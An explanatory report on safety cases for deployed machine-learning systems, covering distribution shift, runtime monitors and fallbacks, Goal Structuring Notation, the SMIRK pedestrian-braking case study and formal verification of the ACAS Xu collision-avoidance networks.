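# How runtime monitoring and robustness combine into a safety case for deployed AI systems

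## How deployed AI systems fail and what a safety case argues

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. Operators of British nuclear plants adopted the practice in 1965, and the offshore oil industry, the railways and defence suppliers took it up later. The practice now extends to artificial intelligence. On 24 June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted the first worldwide rules for fully driverless vehicles, which centre on a safety-case approach, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, note that the AI developers Anthropic and Google DeepMind include safety cases in their safety policies.

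The safety case for a system that contains a machine-learning model usually rests on robustness and runtime monitoring. Robustness is the degree to which the model keeps behaving correctly when its inputs change or somebody attacks it. A runtime monitor is a component that watches the system in operation and raises an alarm or blocks an output. Engineers need both because they cannot check a learned model the way they check ordinary software. A neural network learns to recognise pedestrians from examples rather than from a written rule, so engineers have no specification to compare it with, and there are far too many possible camera images to test them all.

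### How models fail in use

The simplest failures are wrong answers on ordinary inputs. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) reports that the best model is close to 91% accurate on ImageNet, a standard test in which a model names the object in a photograph, when the test photographs resemble the training photographs. That is about one wrong answer in eleven, with no unusual images and no interference. The model's confidence is a poor guide to which answers are wrong, since a neural network can report a high score for a wrong answer.

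Other failures come from distribution shift, a difference between the inputs a model receives in use and those in its training and test data. In covariate shift, only the appearance of the input changes. Fog, snow, dusk or a faulty camera sensor alters the image of a pedestrian, but the right answer is still "pedestrian". In semantic shift, the content itself is new, as when a pedestrian detector trained on summer footage encounters people in winter coats, or a truck lies on its side across the road. In the extreme case, the model has no label for the object. Ferreira and colleagues describe a driving model whose categories did not include dogs, so any label it gives a dog crossing the road is wrong. They classify such inputs separately as "novelty", while Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, count them as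 semantic shift.

The distinction matters mostly because the two cases need different remedies. Software that removes haze, or a second sensor, may recover a usable picture in fog. Neither helps much with the dog, because the model has no category for dogs, however clear the picture is.

Engineers try to limit a system's exposure to shift by stating its operational design domain, the conditions under which it is meant to work, such as weather, place, time of day, speed and type of user. This gives only limited protection, because a shift can occur entirely inside the permitted domain. For example, a car's stated conditions may include light snow even though its training footage contains hardly any. Limits on altitude or visibility are also much easier to specify than the arrangements of pixels a vision model can handle.

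An adversarial input is an input chosen to make a model fail. Ferreira and colleagues mention an attacker who paints black lines on a road so that a driving model mistakes them for a lane. Attacks on language models are usually text, and a jailbreak is an adversarial input that gets the model to give help its developer meant to block. Attacks undermine the statistics on which the rest of a safety argument depends, because someone who knows about a weakness can exploit it every day, even if ordinary use would almost never expose it. A low error rate in normal service is therefore weak evidence of performance under attack. For this reason, developers use red teaming, in which people or programs try to make the system fail before an outsider does.

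### Robustness, monitors and fallbacks

A system's robustness is always relative to a particular kind of disturbance. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with six neural networks that sort small pictures into ten categories. Their accuracy on clean pictures ranged from 47% to 85%. The experimenters then added haze, blur or a change of contrast in increasing amounts and recorded the level at which each network began to fail. All six got worse, but at different rates, and the best network at one level of haze was not the best at another. A ranking based on clean pictures would have been a poor guide for choosing a network to work in fog.

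Tests of this kind are good evidence of how a model handles haze, but not of how it handles an overturned truck, and no list of tests can cover everything that might change on a public road. Even a model that withstood every change on the list would still make some errors on ordinary inputs. For both reasons, the system also needs a runtime monitor.

In traditional engineering, a monitor can be very simple. Ferreira and colleagues describe a mobile factory robot that must not run into people. A laser measures the distance to the nearest obstacle, the monitor compares it with the robot's braking distance, and the robot stops if the margin is too small. The safety goal translates directly into a quantity the monitor can measure. This is seldom possible with learned perception. If a neural network processing camera images reports an empty road, the monitor has no correct answer to check the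 report against at that moment, and a second system good enough to supply one would probably be another neural network that could also be wrong.

Monitors of learned models therefore rely on indirect signs of error. An out-of-distribution detector flags inputs unlike the training data. Other monitors check whether the system is within its stated operating conditions, or look for unusual patterns inside the model or in its outputs. Indirect signs can cause both false alarms and missed errors. Dario and colleagues stress that a model may handle some unfamiliar inputs well and fail on some familiar ones. An out-of-distribution detector would needlessly reject the former and accept the latter.

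An alarm also prevents harm only if it triggers a fallback, such as stopping the system, handing over to a person, or switching to a simpler controller. Ferreira and colleagues found that most studies of monitoring don't investigate the fallback. This is a serious gap because the usual fallbacks are not reliably safe. Handing over to a human driver is dangerous when the driver has only a second to react, and emergency braking may be dangerous on a motorway. A simpler controller is attractive if one exists, but a vehicle that needs a neural network to detect the road may have no simpler way to detect it.

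A good monitor also cannot make up for a poor model. If the model errs constantly, the monitor either raises the alarm constantly, which keeps the system in fallback most of the time, or misses many of the errors. Safety therefore depends on both the model's robustness and the monitor, and engineers use a safety case to try to show that the two together are sufficient.

### Where safety cases come from

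In 1957 a plutonium-producing reactor at Windscale, in north-west England, caught fire. The accident led to Britain's first Nuclear Installations Act and to a nuclear inspectorate, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *UK celebrates 40 years of regulation*, and in 1965 the industry adopted safety cases. The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) still requires licensees, under a standard licence condition, to produce an adequate safety case for any operation that may affect safety.

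Safety cases belong to goal-setting regulation, which states what operators must achieve and leaves them to work out how. Wilkinson (2002), in *Safety Cases*, contrasts this with prescriptive regulation using two British rules of the 1960s. The prescriptive rule forbade the use of a power press after a change of tools until an appointed person had inspected and tested every safety device on it. The goal-setting rule required factory owners to fence dangerous machinery securely, but left them to work out which parts were dangerous and how to fence them. A safety case takes goal-setting much further. The operator identifies the hazards, explains how it controls them and argues that the remaining risk is as low as reasonably practicable, meaning that the cost of reducing it further would be out of all proportion to the benefit. A competent, independent regulator then challenges the argument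 and can forbid the activity if the argument has serious gaps.

The offshore regime that Wilkinson describes differs from self-regulation because the operator's own account of its controls becomes binding once the regulator accepts it, and running the plant any other way is an offence.

Other industries mostly adopted safety cases after disasters. After an explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 men in 1988, Lord Cullen's inquiry endorsed safety cases, and offshore operators then had to produce them. Habli and colleagues link the railways' adoption of safety cases to the King's Cross fire of 1987 and the Clapham rail accident of 1988, and their adoption in high-rise housing to the Grenfell Tower fire of 2017, which killed 72 people. The definition that writers on AI now cite most often comes from the Ministry of Defence's Standard 00-56. It limits the claim of safety to "a specific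 application in a specific operating environment", so a safety case can't claim that a system is safe in general.

Wilkinson thinks operators gain more from preparing a safety case than from the finished document. On one platform from the 1970s, engineers writing the safety case noticed long runs of pressure-relief pipe, in place since an earlier modification, that had no emergency shutdown valves. The operator spent about £6 million fixing the problem. A safety case can also decay into paperwork, and critics doubt that safety cases in general have proved their worth, but this example shows the purpose of preparing one. Engineers who have to explain why a system is safe can discover hazards they had missed.

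### Claims, arguments and evidence on paper

A long prose argument is hard to check because a missing step is easy to overlook. Researchers at the University of York therefore devised Goal Structuring Notation in the early 1990s, which presents the argument as a diagram. The current definition is the *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) from the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a British association of safety engineers.

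In the notation, each claim is called a "goal" and appears in a rectangle. It must be a full statement that could be true or false, such as "System X can tolerate single component failures". Evidence, such as a test report, a fault analysis or a log, is called a "solution" and appears in a circle. A parallelogram holds a "strategy", the reasoning that connects a claim to the smaller claims beneath it, such as arguing that the designers have dealt with each hazard in turn. Other symbols record the context in which a claim applies, its assumptions and the justification for arguing in that way. Solid arrowheads mean "supported by" and hollow ones mean "in the context of". The arrows may not form a loop, since a claim would then support itself.

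The diagram's only benefit is that someone reading from the top can stop at any rectangle and ask whether the items below it, if true, would be enough to support its claim. SCSC stresses that drawing an argument in this notation does nothing to establish that the argument is true.

### Four claims

Whatever the application, a safety case for a monitored AI system has to establish the same four things:

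1. The model rarely errs in its stated conditions.
2. A monitor notices when the model errs or when the conditions no longer hold.
3. The response to an alarm is safe and fast enough.
4. All this stays true in service.

Robustness is the main support for the first claim, and runtime monitoring for the second. The third and fourth get less research and are at least as easy to undermine. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) lists "defeaters", reasons the argument for a monitor might fail. For example, an overzealous monitor's interventions might make the wider system unsafe, or a monitor might go out of date as sensors degrade or the surroundings change. One remedy it lists is to run the monitor on a separate computer system, which reduces the risk of common-cause failure, where a single cause, such as a power fault, defeats several protections at once.

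Regulators have begun to require the fourth claim. Under the new rules for driverless vehicles, manufacturers must show before release that the system poses no unreasonable risk, and must then monitor and report its performance on the road, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026).

A small example shows how the claims fit together. Habli and colleagues describe a satellite with a neural network on board that looks for wildfires in the images it takes and alerts the emergency services. The network is to find 95% of the active fires in its images, and the service is to pass on a warning within three hours of a fire's start. Suppose that the designers add a monitor, which flags images on which the network looks unreliable, and a fallback, which sends those images to analysts on the ground. (The monitor and the analysts are inventions for the sake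 of the example.) In words, the argument tree would look like this:

- **Goal:** The alert service is acceptably safe for the fire brigades of one region. *Context:* this satellite, this region, cloud cover below a stated limit. *Assumption:* the designers have identified every way in which the service could contribute to harm.
  - **Strategy:** Argue from the network's errors, their detection, the response to them and their change over time.
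    - **Goal 1:** Within the stated conditions the network finds at least 95% of active fires. *Evidence:* results on images of known fires, including images with added haze and sensor noise.
    - **Goal 2:** The monitor flags most images in which the network misses a fire, and any image with too much cloud. *Evidence:* the monitor's record on the network's known misses.
    - **Goal 3:** Analysts examine a flagged image in time for a warning within three hours. *Evidence:* timed drills, some of them on days with many alarms.
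    - **Goal 4:** Goals 1 to 3 remain true as the sensor ages and the land changes. *Evidence:* a monthly comparison with the fires that crews on the ground report.

An argument in this form is useful largely because it makes gaps easy to find, and even this toy example has several. Goal 2 covers only "most" images, and a regulator would want a figure. The assumption at the top is very large. The tree also omits false alerts, which can send crews to the wrong valley while a real fire burns in the next one. Habli and colleagues treat false alerts as a separate hazard with its own limit.

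A tree for a real product needs more than these technical branches. The BIG (balanced, integrated and grounded) argument, which Habli and colleagues at York published in March 2025, is a current template for the whole tree. It joins several arguments that specialists had tended to write separately. An ethical argument at the top addresses who benefits from the system, who carries the risk and whether that division is fair. The next argument down covers the complete system, including its operators and monitors. It rests on arguments about the models inside, with one pattern for single-purpose models, such as pedestrian detectors, and another for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots.

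The system-level part of the template matches the four claims closely. Its main claim is that the system is sufficiently safe throughout its operational life, which includes safety both inside and outside the defined operating context. Safety inside the context depends mostly on the model, while safety outside it depends mostly on the monitor and the fallback. The phrase "throughout its operational life" amounts to the fourth claim. The pattern for general-purpose models is the least settled part, because a model that can do almost anything has no obvious operating context. *What's Your Context* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2025) addresses this problem, starting from the BIG argument.

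### The basic arithmetic

The first three claims combine into a simple sum. Harm follows if the model errs and the monitor misses the error, or if the monitor catches the error but the fallback fails:

**Chance of harm per use = P(model errs and monitor misses it) + P(model errs, monitor catches it and fallback fails)**

As an example with invented rates, the network processes 10,000 satellite images, each with a fire in it, and misses 5% of the fires, or 500. The monitor flags 80% of those misses, or 400, and fails to flag the other 100. The analysts respond too late to 10% of the flagged misses, or 40. In total, 140 fires go without a timely warning, or 1.4%, compared with 5% for the network alone.

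How much the total falls depends on which part improves. A perfect monitor would reduce it to 50, because the analysts would receive all 500 misses and still be late with a tenth of them. Perfect analysts would reduce it to 100. Halving the network's errors would halve both terms and bring the total to 70, provided that the monitor still catches 80% of the remaining errors. It might not, because a better network could leave only the hard cases, which might be hard for the monitor too.

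The 80% therefore has to be measured on the network's own misses. A monitor that flags 80% of strange-looking images in general may flag far fewer of the images that the network gets wrong. Thin cloud, for example, could cause the network to miss a fire without making the image strange enough for the monitor to flag. How much such shared weaknesses undermine a stack of protections is a large, separate question.

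*Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (2022) names these quantities. If every error counts equally, the residual hazard is the share of all cases in which the model errs and the monitor misses it, here 1%. The safety gain is the share in which the monitor catches an error, here 4%. Together they equal the network's original 5% error rate. The paper also defines an availability cost, the share of all cases in which the monitor rejects a correct output. If the monitor also flags 4% of the 9,500 fires that the network found correctly, it rejects 380 images, and the availability cost is 3.8%.

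The two-term formula leaves out the effects of false alarms, which can be worse than inconvenience. Suppose a flagged image goes to the analysts instead of straight to the fire brigade. If the analysts are also late with a tenth of the flagged images in which the network had correctly found a fire, another 38 warnings arrive too late, and the total rises from 140 to 178. The formula is complete only where a false alarm does no harm. It can also overstate harm, because it counts every unhandled error as harmful, and many are not. Ferreira and colleagues point out that a car that mistakes a tree for a street lamp may drive exactly as it would have anyway, whereas a car that fails to detect a pedestrian may kill someone.

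## A pedestrian braking system with one learned detector and one monitor

SMIRK is an experimental driver-assistance system that brakes a car when it is about to hit a pedestrian. It runs only in a simulator, and RISE, the Swedish research institute that maintains the software, forbids its use in real vehicles (*SMIRK* project page). The system is still worth studying because its code, images and entire safety case are public, so anyone can compare the claims with the test results. In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) present what they believe is the first completely open safety case for a learned component of a driver-assistance system.

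The operational design domain is simple. The car drives at up to 70 km/h on a single-lane country road, in clear daylight, with no other traffic. At most one pedestrian is present, upright, and either standing still or moving in a straight line at constant speed. The team chose these conditions so that it could finish a complete safety case, though the case was still large.

### From radar to brakes

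When the radar reports an object, SMIRK calculates the time to collision from the relative speeds. If less than four seconds remain, it sends the latest camera image to YOLOv5s, a small, fast object-detection network that draws a box around each possible pedestrian and scores it. A score above 0.448 counts as a detection. A second network, an autoencoder, then checks whether the contents of the box resemble the training images, and a few hand-written rules reject impossible detections, such as a pedestrian in mid-air. If the detection passes every check, the car brakes at full force. Otherwise, SMIRK leaves the driver in control.

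The monitor therefore acts only after the detector has reported a pedestrian. It can cancel braking but not start it, so it gives no protection when the detector misses a pedestrian.

An autoencoder compresses an image and then tries to rebuild it. SMIRK's compresses its input by about 97%, to 1,024 numbers. The team trained it on the same kind of images as the detector, so it should rebuild simulated pedestrians well and distort anything else. SMIRK treats an object as unfamiliar if the reconstruction error, the average squared difference between the original and rebuilt pixels, exceeds 0.004. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, that would be a typical difference of about 6%.

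The team set this threshold using cylinders, the only non-human objects in the development images. It chose roughly the value at which the number of validation images the monitor rejected would equal the number that showed cylinders. This threshold separates the two groups perfectly if every cylinder has a larger error than every pedestrian. If the errors overlap, the monitor accepts some cylinders and rejects an equal number of pedestrians.

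The results also depended on which pixels the autoencoder received. Borg and colleagues first gave it the whole camera image, which looked promising for detecting nightfall or heavy fog. But a cone on the road changes so few pixels that it hardly affects the average error. Cropping the image to the detected box and stretching the contents to a standard shape worked best.

SMIRK also applies the rule "once an anomaly, always an anomaly". After the monitor rejects an object once, SMIRK ignores that object for the rest of the encounter. This prevents a rejected cone from triggering the brakes in a later image, but one wrong rejection also switches off emergency braking for a real pedestrian. The rule assumes that each scene contains only one object. On a busy street, SMIRK would have to keep track of which object it had rejected.

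### From hazard to evidence

The safety case follows the method in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021). Its six stages produce 34 pieces of evidence, and ready-made argument patterns in Goal Structuring Notation connect them.

Stage 1 establishes what the learned component must contribute to the car's safety. A workshop identified two hazards. The first is a missed pedestrian, which is likely to be fatal, although the driver can still brake. The second is "ghost braking", an emergency stop for something that is not a pedestrian. This can also be fatal, and the driver has almost no chance of counteracting it. One system requirement covers both: SMIRK must brake if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent.

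Stage 2 turns that sentence into requirements for the component. The "if" becomes a duty to recognise pedestrians whenever the radar reports less than four seconds to collision, and the "only if" becomes a duty to reject input that does not resemble the training data. The team then added numerical limits:

- The component must identify pedestrians with 93% accuracy within 80 metres.
- It may miss pedestrians in at most 7% of images within 50 metres.
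- It may make false detections in at most 0.1% of images within 80 metres.

Under further requirements, a pedestrian's pose, size and appearance must not affect detection. The 93% figure comes from a worked example in the AMLAS guidance, and the team then checked it in its own tests. Nobody derived it from a tolerable number of collisions, so a regulator can infer little from it about how many people the system would fail to protect.

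In Stage 3 the team specified data that would be relevant, complete, balanced and accurate. For instance, the requirement about appearance led to a requirement for images of every type of pedestrian expected on the simulated road. The team sent eight human figures through 616 scripted scenarios each, and five simple shapes through 20 each. It then divided the images by figure:

| Set of images | Human figures | Other objects |
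|---|---|---|
| Development | Two men, one woman | Cylinder |
| Internal test | One man, one woman | Sphere, cone |
| Independent verification | One woman, one child, one male construction worker | Cube, pyramid |

The tests therefore used only figures that neither network had been trained on. The split also left only three figures for training, none of them a child or a construction worker.

In Stage 4, which covers training and the internal test, the team set the detector's cut-off at 0.448, aiming to meet the limit on false detections with some margin. In Stage 5, engineers from Infotiv, a project partner that had no part in developing the model, tested the detector on the verification images. Stage 6 covers putting the component into the simulated car, testing the complete system and recording its known weaknesses in an "erroneous behaviour log".

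*Safety assurance of Machine Learning for autonomous systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and Picardi, 2025) is the York group's later journal version of the method. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) extends the method to systems that learn by trial and error.

### What the tests found

Borg and colleagues count a detection as false if the predicted box and the true box overlap too little, meaning that the area they share is less than half of the area they cover together. A false detection can therefore be a cone, or a real pedestrian with a badly placed box. The results within 80 metres were as follows:

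| Test | Result | Detector alone | Detector with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal (105,588 images) | False detections | 444 (0.42%) | 13 (0.012%) |
| | Missed pedestrians | 173 | 193 |
| Verification (158,066 images) | False detections | 330 (0.21%) | 23 (0.015%) |
| | Missed pedestrians | 210 | 2,972 |

In the internal test, the detector alone made about four times as many false detections as its limit allowed. The monitor rejected every sphere and cone, and the 13 false detections that remained were badly placed boxes around pedestrians. The safety claim depends on the monitor, because without it the component fails one of its requirements. Adding the monitor seemed to do little harm, with 20 more missed pedestrians in more than 100,000 images.

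Those 20 are part of the monitor's availability cost. In SMIRK this cost is itself a hazard, because the car fails to brake for a person when the monitor rejects a correct output.

The independent verification showed how large that cost could be. The monitor removed 307 false detections but added 2,762 missed pedestrians, or nine for each false detection removed. All the additional misses were within 50 metres, and 2,546 of them were images of the construction worker. The detector on its own had missed the worker only 54 times, so it recognised the figure well and the monitor discarded the correct results. Probably the worker looked too different from the three figures on which the team had trained the autoencoder. (The nine-to-one ratio is no forecast for a real road, since 97% of the test images contained a pedestrian.)

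Borg and colleagues conclude that the component met all its requirements, and on average it did meet the main ones. With the monitor, the miss rate within 50 metres rose from 0.18% to 3.2%, still below the limit of 7%. But the miss rate for the construction worker appears to have been higher. Each figure went through the same scenarios, so the worker should appear in roughly a third of the close images, or about 31,000. On that estimate, the complete component missed the worker in about 8% of them, which exceeds the general limit and is hard to reconcile with the requirement that appearance must not matter. The team separately checked children, whom it considered the most troublesome group, and the component passed with a miss rate of 0.81%. The team reported no such check for the worker.

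The result for consecutive images is also doubtful. The written requirement allows the component to miss a pedestrian more than once in at most 1% of five-image sequences, but the test report uses a limit of 3%. With the monitor, 2.3% of the verification sequences failed, so whether the component passes depends on which limit is correct.

The tests of the complete system went better. The team chose 25 pedestrian scenarios from 2,430 possible combinations of conditions, enough to cover every pair of conditions, such as a fast car with a distant pedestrian. SMIRK braked at the first possible moment in all 25 and avoided a collision in 23. In one of the two collisions, a pedestrian 20 metres away ran towards a car travelling at 16 metres per second, and braking barely reduced the speed. In the other, the pedestrian started 15 metres away, and the car slowed from 11 to about 3 metres per second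 before impact. Neither network made a mistake in these two runs, but the car had too little road left to stop in time.

SMIRK also ignored the simple shapes in all 13 scenarios designed to provoke ghost braking, and it passed when the team repeated every scenario with small random changes. The results are encouraging, but there were too few runs to rule out a problem like the construction worker's. If the monitor wrongly rejected a pedestrian in 3% of encounters, 50 independent runs would still all succeed about one time in five.

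### How far the argument holds

The evidence for the monitor comes from simulated spheres, cubes, cones, pyramids and cylinders, none of which looks much like a person. A deer, a cyclist or a life-size advertisement would be a harder test, but the simulated road has none of these. Borg and colleagues acknowledge the problem. Their simulator contains only what somebody adds to a script, and the scenery hardly varies apart from drifting clouds. They also gave every simple shape the same basic radar signature, and say that more realistic signatures might have changed the results of the system tests.

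Even with these shapes, the monitor was unreliable at close range, where the reconstruction errors of cylinders and pedestrians overlapped. The team blames this on a shortage of close-up training images, and it switched the monitor off for objects less than 10 metres away. At that distance, only the detector and the hand-written rules prevent ghost braking.

A more general objection to using reconstruction error as an alarm is that a linear autoencoder can perfectly rebuild inputs that lie far from all its training data, as *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* (Bouman and Heskes, 2025) proves. Suppose every training example is a pair of equal numbers, such as (1, 1), (2, 2) or (3, 3), and the autoencoder compresses each pair to a single number. It learns the diagonal line on which the pairs lie, and the reconstruction error measures only a point's distance from that line. The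 autoencoder will therefore rebuild (1000, 1000) without error, although that point is far from every example, while it turns the much closer (1, 3) into (2, 2).

Bouman and Heskes found similar failures in more complex networks. They trained one on handwritten 4s, 5s and 7s, then constructed an image that resembled none of these digits. The network reconstructed this image with an error of 0.014, while the lowest error for any training digit was 8.47. Not every network they trained failed this way, but a user with only normal data can't tell in advance whether a given network will fail on future inputs. They recommend searching for strange images that the autoencoder reconstructs well. They did not examine SMIRK, but its published tests include no such search, so the perfect record against simple shapes is weak evidence about other objects.

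The construction worker shows the opposite weakness, because the monitor rejected a person whom the detector had recognised. The worker was a permitted pedestrian but absent from the training images, so the shift occurred inside the operational design domain. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the similar example of a rare traffic sign that appears in only a few training images. More varied training figures might well have solved this problem, but the team would then have needed new figures to verify the system again.

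Other parts of the argument are thin because of the project's scope. The safety case covers only the learned component and excludes deliberate attacks. As RISE explains, it assumes the rest of the car's development satisfies ISO 26262, the main safety standard for automotive electronics and software. The claim that the component will stay safe in operation rests largely on the same autoencoder and rules, and there is no plan for tracking performance over months of use. This matters little for SMIRK because a simulated camera does not age, but a real car would need much more.

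Newcomers struggled to understand how a detected pedestrian could count as a false detection, so Borg and colleagues recommend training the whole project team in the measures. They also found that choosing the "best" version of a network involves a safety decision. The standard YOLOv5 formula gives 90% of the weight to average precision over ten overlap thresholds, from 0.5 to 0.95, and 10% to precision at 0.5 alone. The team used only the 0.5 threshold because a single measure was easier to interpret. Liability concerns made the industrial partners so reluctant to attach their names to a public safety case that the team largely removed the record of who had contributed what, which it accepts weakens the work.

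Later researchers have used SMIRK mainly as a reference example. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (2026) lists it among the existing safety cases for learned driving components. Members of the original team moved on to real driving data in *Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection Performance on Autonomous Driving Datasets* (2024). Borg and colleagues were still waiting for an international standard on AI in road vehicles. The resulting specification, ISO/PAS 8800, is now available, and BSI's *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for ML components* (2025) shows how to apply it to a learned object detector.

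## An aircraft collision-avoidance network with proofs and a fallback

SMIRK's developers could only test its networks, because nobody can write down exactly which camera images show a pedestrian. ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones, is an easier case because its neural networks take five numbers rather than an image, and engineers already have trusted tables of the advice the networks should reproduce. They can therefore prove statements about the networks for whole ranges of inputs, and keep part of the tables as a fallback for situations where the networks give the wrong advice.

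### From tables to networks

ACAS Xu is the version for drones of ACAS X, a new generation of the collision alarms that large airliners must carry. It tells a drone how to turn away from another aircraft, called the intruder. Every second it picks one of five advisories: "clear of conflict", which means the drone can hold its course, or a weak (1.5 degrees per second) or strong (3 degrees per second) turn to the left or right.

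The designers treated avoidance as a decision under uncertainty, balanced the risk of collision against the nuisance of needless alerts, and stored a precomputed score for each advisory in large tables. In flight, the system looks up the current situation and chooses the advisory with the lowest score. Seven quantities describe the situation: the distance to the intruder, two angles, the two aircraft's speeds, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory.

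The tables take up more than 2 GB according to *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) and 4 GB according to Pagetti (2023), and either is a lot for certified aircraft hardware. Researchers at Stanford therefore trained 45 small networks to reproduce the scores, one for each combination of five possible previous advisories and nine values of the time until separation is lost. Each network takes the other five quantities as input and has six hidden layers with 300 nodes in total. Together the networks need less than 3 MB.

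Replacing the table with a network saves memory but makes the answers harder to check. Engineers can check every entry in a table, because the number of entries is finite. A network gives an answer for every combination of distance, angle and speed, including those between the table's entries, and a correct answer at one point does not guarantee a correct answer nearby. Networks also reproduce sudden jumps poorly. When the distance falls below about 5,000 feet, some of the scores jump from 0 to 15,000, and a small network tends to smooth out the jump. Its advice is then least accurate at short range, where a mistake is most dangerous. An earlier certification method relied on 1.5 million simulated encounters, but Katz and colleagues point out that no number of simulations can rule out a fault between the simulated points.

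### How a solver proves a property

Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a system has a stated property for every input in a stated set. One common property is local robustness. A network is locally robust at an input *x*, within a distance δ, if it gives the same advisory for every input *x′* that satisfies

**|x′ⱼ − xⱼ| ≤ δ for each of the input numbers j**

The advice must stay the same even if all the inputs change at once, each by up to δ in either direction. Other properties cover larger input regions, such as the requirement that the network never advise "clear of conflict" when the intruder is close and directly ahead.

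To check a property, a solver searches for an input that violates it. If it finds one, the property is false, and engineers can examine that input as a counterexample. If the solver can show that no such input exists, the property is proved.

The difficulty comes from the hidden nodes, which are rectified linear units (ReLUs). A ReLU leaves a positive number unchanged and turns a negative number into 0. If each node were fixed as "on" (passing its input through) or "off" (returning 0), the network would reduce to linear equations, which standard methods solve quickly. But 300 nodes have 2³⁰⁰ combinations of on and off, or about 2 followed by 90 zeros. Katz and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-complete, so probably no method is fast on every network.

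Reluplex, their solver, avoids most of these combinations. A network with one input and two hidden nodes is enough to show how:

**output = max(0, x) + max(0, −x)**

Suppose we want to know whether any input between 0 and 1 gives an output between 0.5 and 1. The solver starts with every value at 0 and repairs whatever is inconsistent. The output is too low, so the solver raises it to 0.5. The first node must then return 0.5, so its input must be 0.5, and so must *x*. The second node receives −0.5 and returns 0, which is consistent with the other values. The solver has found an example without having to guess whether any node was on or off.

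Now suppose the task is to prove that no input between −1 and 1 gives an output above 1. Each node can return anything from 0 to 1, so bounding the nodes separately gives a limit of 2, which is too loose to prove the property. The solver then splits the problem into two cases. If the first node is on, *x* is at least 0, the second node returns 0 and the output is at most 1. If the first node is off, *x* is at most 0, the first node returns 0 and the output is again at most 1. The property therefore holds. Reluplex splits only on nodes that repeated repairs have failed to settle. In the ACAS Xu networks, fixing the on/off states of about a tenth of the nodes was often enough to determine all the others.

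### What solvers have proved

Katz and colleagues checked ten properties, some on a single network and some on most of the 45. The table lists seven in simplified form. The solver proved the other three, each on one network.

| Property | Networks | Result in 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| With a distant, much slower intruder, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a set value | 45 | 41 proved, 4 out of time |
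| In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | 1 proved, 35 refuted |
| With an intruder directly ahead, the advice is never "clear of conflict" (two versions) | 42 each | All proved |
| With an intruder close by and approaching from the left, the advice is "strong right" | 1 | Proved |
| With a large vertical separation, the advice is never a strong turn | 1 | Out of time |
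| With a large vertical separation, "weak left" is followed only by "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Refuted |

The last refutation exposed a real fault in the network, which disagreed with the tables, as simulations had already suggested. The team planned to retrain it. Proving the first property took more than four and a half days of computing. Local robustness became much harder to prove as the distance grew. At one test point, the solver took six seconds for δ = 0.01 and about four hours for δ = 0.1. The team tested local robustness at only five points on one network.

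Solvers have improved a lot since then. In the latest annual contest, each had 116 seconds for each of 186 ACAS Xu queries, covering the same ten properties. Three solvers answered all 186, proving 139 and refuting 47, according to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. Many of the answers took only two or three seconds. One of the three, Vibecheck, came second overall. Two researchers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding agent. The contest grew from 8 teams in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) to 13 solvers in 2026.

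Whether a network can be verified no longer depends simply on its size. An ACAS Xu network has about 13,000 parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The winning solver, α,β-CROWN, also proved all 18 properties set for VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, but some of those properties allow only a single pixel to change, so most of the network's behaviour stays fixed. Small vision transformers were harder despite having fewer than 80,000 parameters, and α,β-CROWN proved 123 of their 200 properties. Another solver, ACT, reported proofs of all 200, but the benchmark's designers had removed most of the false properties, so this test would rarely catch a solver that claimed to prove false ones.

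Solvers sometimes return wrong verdicts, which is a problem for a safety case that relies on their proofs. The contest's organisers marked 94 results from the fourth-placed solver, NeuralSAT, as incorrect or lacking a valid counterexample, and one from α,β-CROWN. Many solvers assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers when they run the network, so a property that holds very narrowly on paper may fail on the hardware. Reluplex used rounded arithmetic for speed, and its developers acknowledge that their safeguards against rounding errors do not guarantee a correct verdict. It would be safer to use several independently written solvers and require them to agree. The organisers want solvers eventually to output proofs that a separate program can check.

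### Keeping the tables where the network is wrong

Ten proved properties still leave most of the networks' behaviour unexamined. ANITI, an AI institute in Toulouse, has worked on a more complete approach. Pagetti summarises its hybrid architecture as networks with a "safety net" for places where they reproduce the tables badly. The network is required to agree with the tables everywhere.

The tables' grid divides the possible situations into small boxes, and the tables give an advisory for each corner of a box. The network passes in a box if every advisory it can give anywhere inside matches the tables' advisory for at least one corner. For instance, if the tables give "strong left" at every corner, the network must give "strong left" throughout the box. If they give "strong left" at some corners and "weak left" at the others, the network may give either. This rule is sensible because the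 tables don't specify exactly where between the corners the advisory should change.

The engineers first ran a fast solver that works with approximate ranges and can prove agreement but not disprove it. They then ran slower, exact solvers, including Reluplex, on the remaining boxes. For each box that failed, they kept the original table entries. In flight, a small check module finds the box that contains the current situation. The system uses the stored entries if that box failed and the network otherwise.

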